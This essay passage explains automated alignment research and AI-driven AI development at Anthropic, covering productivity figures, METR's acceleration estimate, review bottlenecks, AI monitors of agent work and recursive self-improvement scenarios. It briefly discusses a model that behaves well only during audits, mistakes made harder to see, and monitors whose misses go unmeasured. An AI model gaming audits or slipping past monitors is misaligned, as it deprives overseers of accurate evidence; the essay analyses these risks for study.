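Whether automated alignment research is practical therefore depends on which part of it one means. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides it as follows:

- Empirical research designs and runs experiments once somebody has decided what to aim for.
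- Conceptual research works out what to aim for, how to achieve it and how to measure it.
- Direct alignment work makes a particular AI system more aligned, for example by checking its training data or supplying AI feedback.

Anthropic's April study and most of the August one were empirical research, while Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 was closer to direct alignment work. In both studies, people did the main conceptual work by choosing the problems and the measures of success. Researchers usually design benchmarks alongside their experiments, but Cotton-Barratt counts benchmark design as conceptual work because it is similarly hard to automate, with no reliable signal of progress for an agent to pursue.

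Empirical alignment research requires much the same skills as making AI more capable, so Cotton-Barratt expects it to be automated without special effort. That makes it more urgent to decide what the agents should measure. Cotton-Barratt thinks automating conceptual research well would nearly solve the alignment problem, because the agents could then prepare the other two kinds of work. Direct work alone might produce a safe system, but it would be hard to be confident that the system was safe, and the same doubt would arise with each new generation.

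Better searching can do harm if the measure of alignment is poor. Cotton-Barratt warns that if developers are better at designing a training process than at measuring whether a model is aligned, optimising for the best available measure could produce a less aligned model than following the process they believe in. Sonnet 5's search carried this risk, because a model that had only learned to behave well during audits would also have scored well. Chen and colleagues rejected solutions that made the model more aware of being tested, but that safeguard depends on how well they can measure such awareness.

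## AI systems doing AI development at Anthropic

The agents that searched for alignment methods worked on problems that people had set up for them. Anthropic also uses Claude for the everyday work of building the next Claude, such as writing training code, running experiments and finding out why a training run crashed. A self-rewarding model trains on its own scores, but people decide how the training works and the model cannot change it. An AI system that does development work can change the training method itself, though only a new model benefits from the change. A bug in its training code also has to get past tests and reviewers before it affects a model, whereas a wrong score in a self-rewarding loop affects the weights directly.

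If AI systems took over all of this work, they would be designing and building their own more capable successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the company had not reached this point and might never reach it, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. They reported that Claude could already work out how to solve a loosely described engineering problem and could match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but was still much worse at choosing what to work on.

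### What Anthropic measured

The June figures come from several kinds of evidence, some much stronger than others.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) | Records of who wrote each line |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much (second quarter of 2026) | Count of lines |
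| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) | A Claude judge |
| Speedup of code that trains a small model | About 3 times (May 2025) | About 52 times (April 2026) | Timing and correctness checks |
| Better next step than a researcher who had gone astray | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) | A Claude judge |

Anthropic says that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. When code takes less effort to write, people also use it for work they would otherwise have skipped. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of work, because nobody would have spent that long on them.

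Claude was writing about 90% of the code by autumn, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an article on Anthropic's October securities filing. This may not be a real increase from the May figure of over 80%, which covers only code merged into production. Anthropic's leaders had already estimated 90% or more by June when they included scripts and experimental code.

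Asking staff about their output gives a lower figure than counting lines of code. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees in research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI model. Anthropic expects the real gain was somewhat smaller. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calls such surveys "flawed but useful", mainly because people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately. METR (2026) explained in May that, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's small sample and wording.

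The training-code test has a clearer result. Claude receives code that trains a small model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude made it 52 times as fast, which shows that it is very good at this kind of optimisation. Anthropic warns against expecting the same speedup in real training, because the figure depends on how much the starting code can be improved. As in the weak-to-strong experiment, somebody had already chosen the goal and a program could score every attempt.

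The coding success rate covers less tidy work, but the judge counts a session as successful if Claude clearly completed the task without needing corrections. An engineer who overlooks a mistake does not correct it, so the rate could rise either because Claude makes fewer mistakes or because its mistakes are harder to see. Experiments with human raters have shown that training can make a model's mistakes harder to see.

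### Choosing the next step

The last measure in the table concerns judgement, which people at Anthropic still consider their main advantage. The company picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour while investigating an open-ended problem with Claude, all from real sessions between January and March. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and each suggested a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time.

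This does not mean that Mythos Preview has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff, because the researcher's choice was known to be poor and even an ordinary suggestion had a good chance of beating it. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

The model's overall win rate would depend on how often researchers make poor choices. If these were the only two kinds of moment, with win rates of 64% and 20%, the model would win more than half the time only if over two thirds of the researchers' choices were poor. That seems unlikely for experienced researchers, though nobody has measured it.

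The second test also partly checks the judge. A judge that always favoured Claude would not have preferred the researcher 80% of the time. The judge could still favour Claude in close cases, as model judges often favour models like themselves. The improvement from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone, because the models were tested on the same moments. But with only 129 moments, the 64% figure has a sampling error of about 8 percentage points either way.

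### How much of the work Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, gives a broader measure. It estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. As IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains, the estimate uses a scale proposed by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no use of AI to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from high-level instructions and people only supervise. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with Claude, and none of it was fully autonomous.

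To produce these figures, Anthropic listed about 15,000 development tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how people and AI systems carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude rated the degree of automation. The index therefore depends partly on Claude's judgment of its own contribution. If that judgment is consistently too high or too low, the rise since February is more reliable than the 26% figure. The index also measures AI's share of tasks rather than its share of progress, and the few decisions that people keep may matter most.

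### Is AI development speeding up?

A company could write far more code and automate a quarter of its tasks without producing better models any faster. A small METR team investigated this possibility between August and October 2026, spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that the index has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

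*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR considers two explanations for the 1.4 figure (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Anthropic's earlier models may have scored too low on the index, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

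METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speedup to AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

Anthropic had been more cautious in public, saying in an August report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible. A doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI would cross a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the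 company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

### Why doubling progress takes much more than doubling labour

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace of overall progress requires a much larger speedup in researchers' work. If better algorithms and more training compute each normally contribute half of progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, since 3 × ½ + ½ = 2.

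Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

With no extra compute, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labour, or four to nine times once Cotra allows for some uncertainty about the first step. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing faster than before to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for today is ten times, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report.

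The result depends heavily on the square-root assumption. If labour counted for 70% and compute for 30%, tripling the rate of discovery would take less than five times the labour. In either case, most of the extra labour doesn't produce progress because something else is in short supply.

### Human review and Amdahl's law

At Anthropic, one of the things in short supply is people's time for reading code. Favaro and Clark explain this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it becomes faster. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

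overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which people spend 20 on review. If AI makes the other 80 hours of work 50 times as fast, that work takes 1.6 hours. The whole project then takes 21.6 hours, so it is only about 4.6 times as fast, and review accounts for 93% of the time. Even if the other work took no time, the project would be only five times as fast. If the other work still took 1.6 hours, halving the review time would raise the speedup to about 8.6 times.

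The pressure is even greater when a team uses the time it saves to write more code. A team that spent a fifth of its time on review and then wrote eight times as much code would need 160% of its previous total working hours to review everything with the same care. It would have to hire more reviewers, review less carefully, or have AI do some of the review.

Amdahl's law is too rigid as a forecast because it assumes the work stays the same. A team can stop reviewing code that hardly matters, or write code in a form that is easier to check. But the law explains why an enormous speedup in coding can only double the pace of progress. Review is also not the only limit, as Anthropic's staff now have many more ideas and new tools than they can pursue.

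### Handing review to Claude

Anthropic has automated part of its code review. A Claude reviewer checks every proposed change to the codebase for bugs and security flaws before the change goes in. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

That is a substantial gain, because skilled engineers had missed all of these bugs. It supports adding Claude to human review, but it is weak evidence on whether Claude could replace the reviewers. Suppose human reviewers catch 80 of every 100 bugs, and Claude catches a third of the 20 they miss. Using both leaves about 13 bugs. If Claude alone catches only 60 of the 100, replacing the reviewers leaves 40. Past incidents cannot show which bugs people would catch and Claude would miss, because reviewers caught those bugs before they caused an incident.

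Claude now writes most of the code it reviews, and models tend to overlook the kinds of mistakes they make themselves. Tests reduce this risk but do not remove it. In a small trial on real software tasks, METR (2025) found that an AI agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review. Models have improved greatly since then, and many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code is now about as good as their own, though not all of them agree.

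Oversight of the agents already depends mostly on AI. According to IT之家, a monitoring system blocked about one in every 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions that agents made in August. A second system examines completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. Only the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000 of those flagged, go to a person.

Focusing human review on the most worrying cases saves scarce time, but it cannot show how much the monitors miss. To measure that, reviewers would need to check a random sample of the work that the monitors did not flag, much as random checks are needed to measure what AI judges miss.

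### How fast could the loop run?

Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures. In the first, which they consider unlikely, progress stalls because research judgement does not improve with more training, or because chips and electricity run short. In the second, AI does most of the development work while people choose directions and judge results, and the gains compound. They think this is where Anthropic is heading. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, and progress depends mainly on the supply of compute. People would then spend most of their effort on oversight, and small flaws in a model's alignment could grow as each generation builds the next.

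The difference between the second and third futures partly depends on whether any slow step remains. Suppose building a model takes 12 months, and each new model halves the time needed for the next. The first four models take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and an unlimited number of further models would fit into the next 1.5 months. If 3 of the original 12 months are training runs and human checks that nobody can shorten, only the other 9 months halve each time, and the first four models take 12, 7.5, 5.25 and about 4.1 months. Progress still speeds up, but every model takes at least 3 months.

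Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expects friction of this kind to dominate. In *Lossy self-improvement*, an Interconnects essay that predates METR's assessment, Lambert agrees that models are now central to AI development but predicts that progress will be closer to linear than exponential. One reason is that agents are good at improving a single number, while the best researchers get many ideas to work together without making the model worse in other ways. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance.

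Another reason is that extra agents soon repeat one another's work. A researcher can make good use of three or four agents, and some can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Finally, organisations add friction because people will still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of compute.

METR's assessment counts against part of this. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. But the doubling concerns well-specified tasks, where Lambert expected the largest gains. Cotra's calculation also implies a very lossy process, in which perhaps ten times the labour produces twice the progress. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether each new model adds useful labour faster than the remaining problems get harder.

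The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, estimates when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than a team of the best human ones. All the forecasters now expect it in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. Previously, even the most bullish of them gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

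The change in the forecast is based largely on METR's estimate. Lifland and colleagues take it to mean that AI has progressed about 1.7 times as fast, which puts the real world five months ahead of their scenario. If the speedup were near the bottom of METR's range, much of the reason for the new forecast would disappear. The forecast also assumes that the acceleration will continue, and a single year of data is not enough to establish that.

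### How long better graders will be enough

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and recently joined OpenAI's board, said in a November interview that the chance of superintelligence within a year is about one third if developers do not slow down. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that fixing reward hacks and building better graders should help with supervising the next few generations of models, but that Christiano does not give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution as they become more capable.

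A few generations of AI systems would once have taken several years, but they could pass much faster if AI development keeps accelerating. People would then have to judge the AI systems' proposed solution when human review was already the slowest part of the work. Christiano therefore wants developers to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, a rival could steal the technology, which would make slowing down much harder.

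Anthropic supports having the option to pause AI development, and says it would expect to slow down or pause temporarily if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. Favaro and Clark argue that if one company stopped alone, it would mostly change which developer leads. They also admit that verification would be hard, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead.

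Anthropic's commercial interests make this position harder to assess. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the June essay appeared a week after the company confidentially filed to go public, and that in February the company had dropped a pledge not to train a model without first guaranteeing that its safety measures were adequate. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic told investors its core plan was to "close the loop" and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed.
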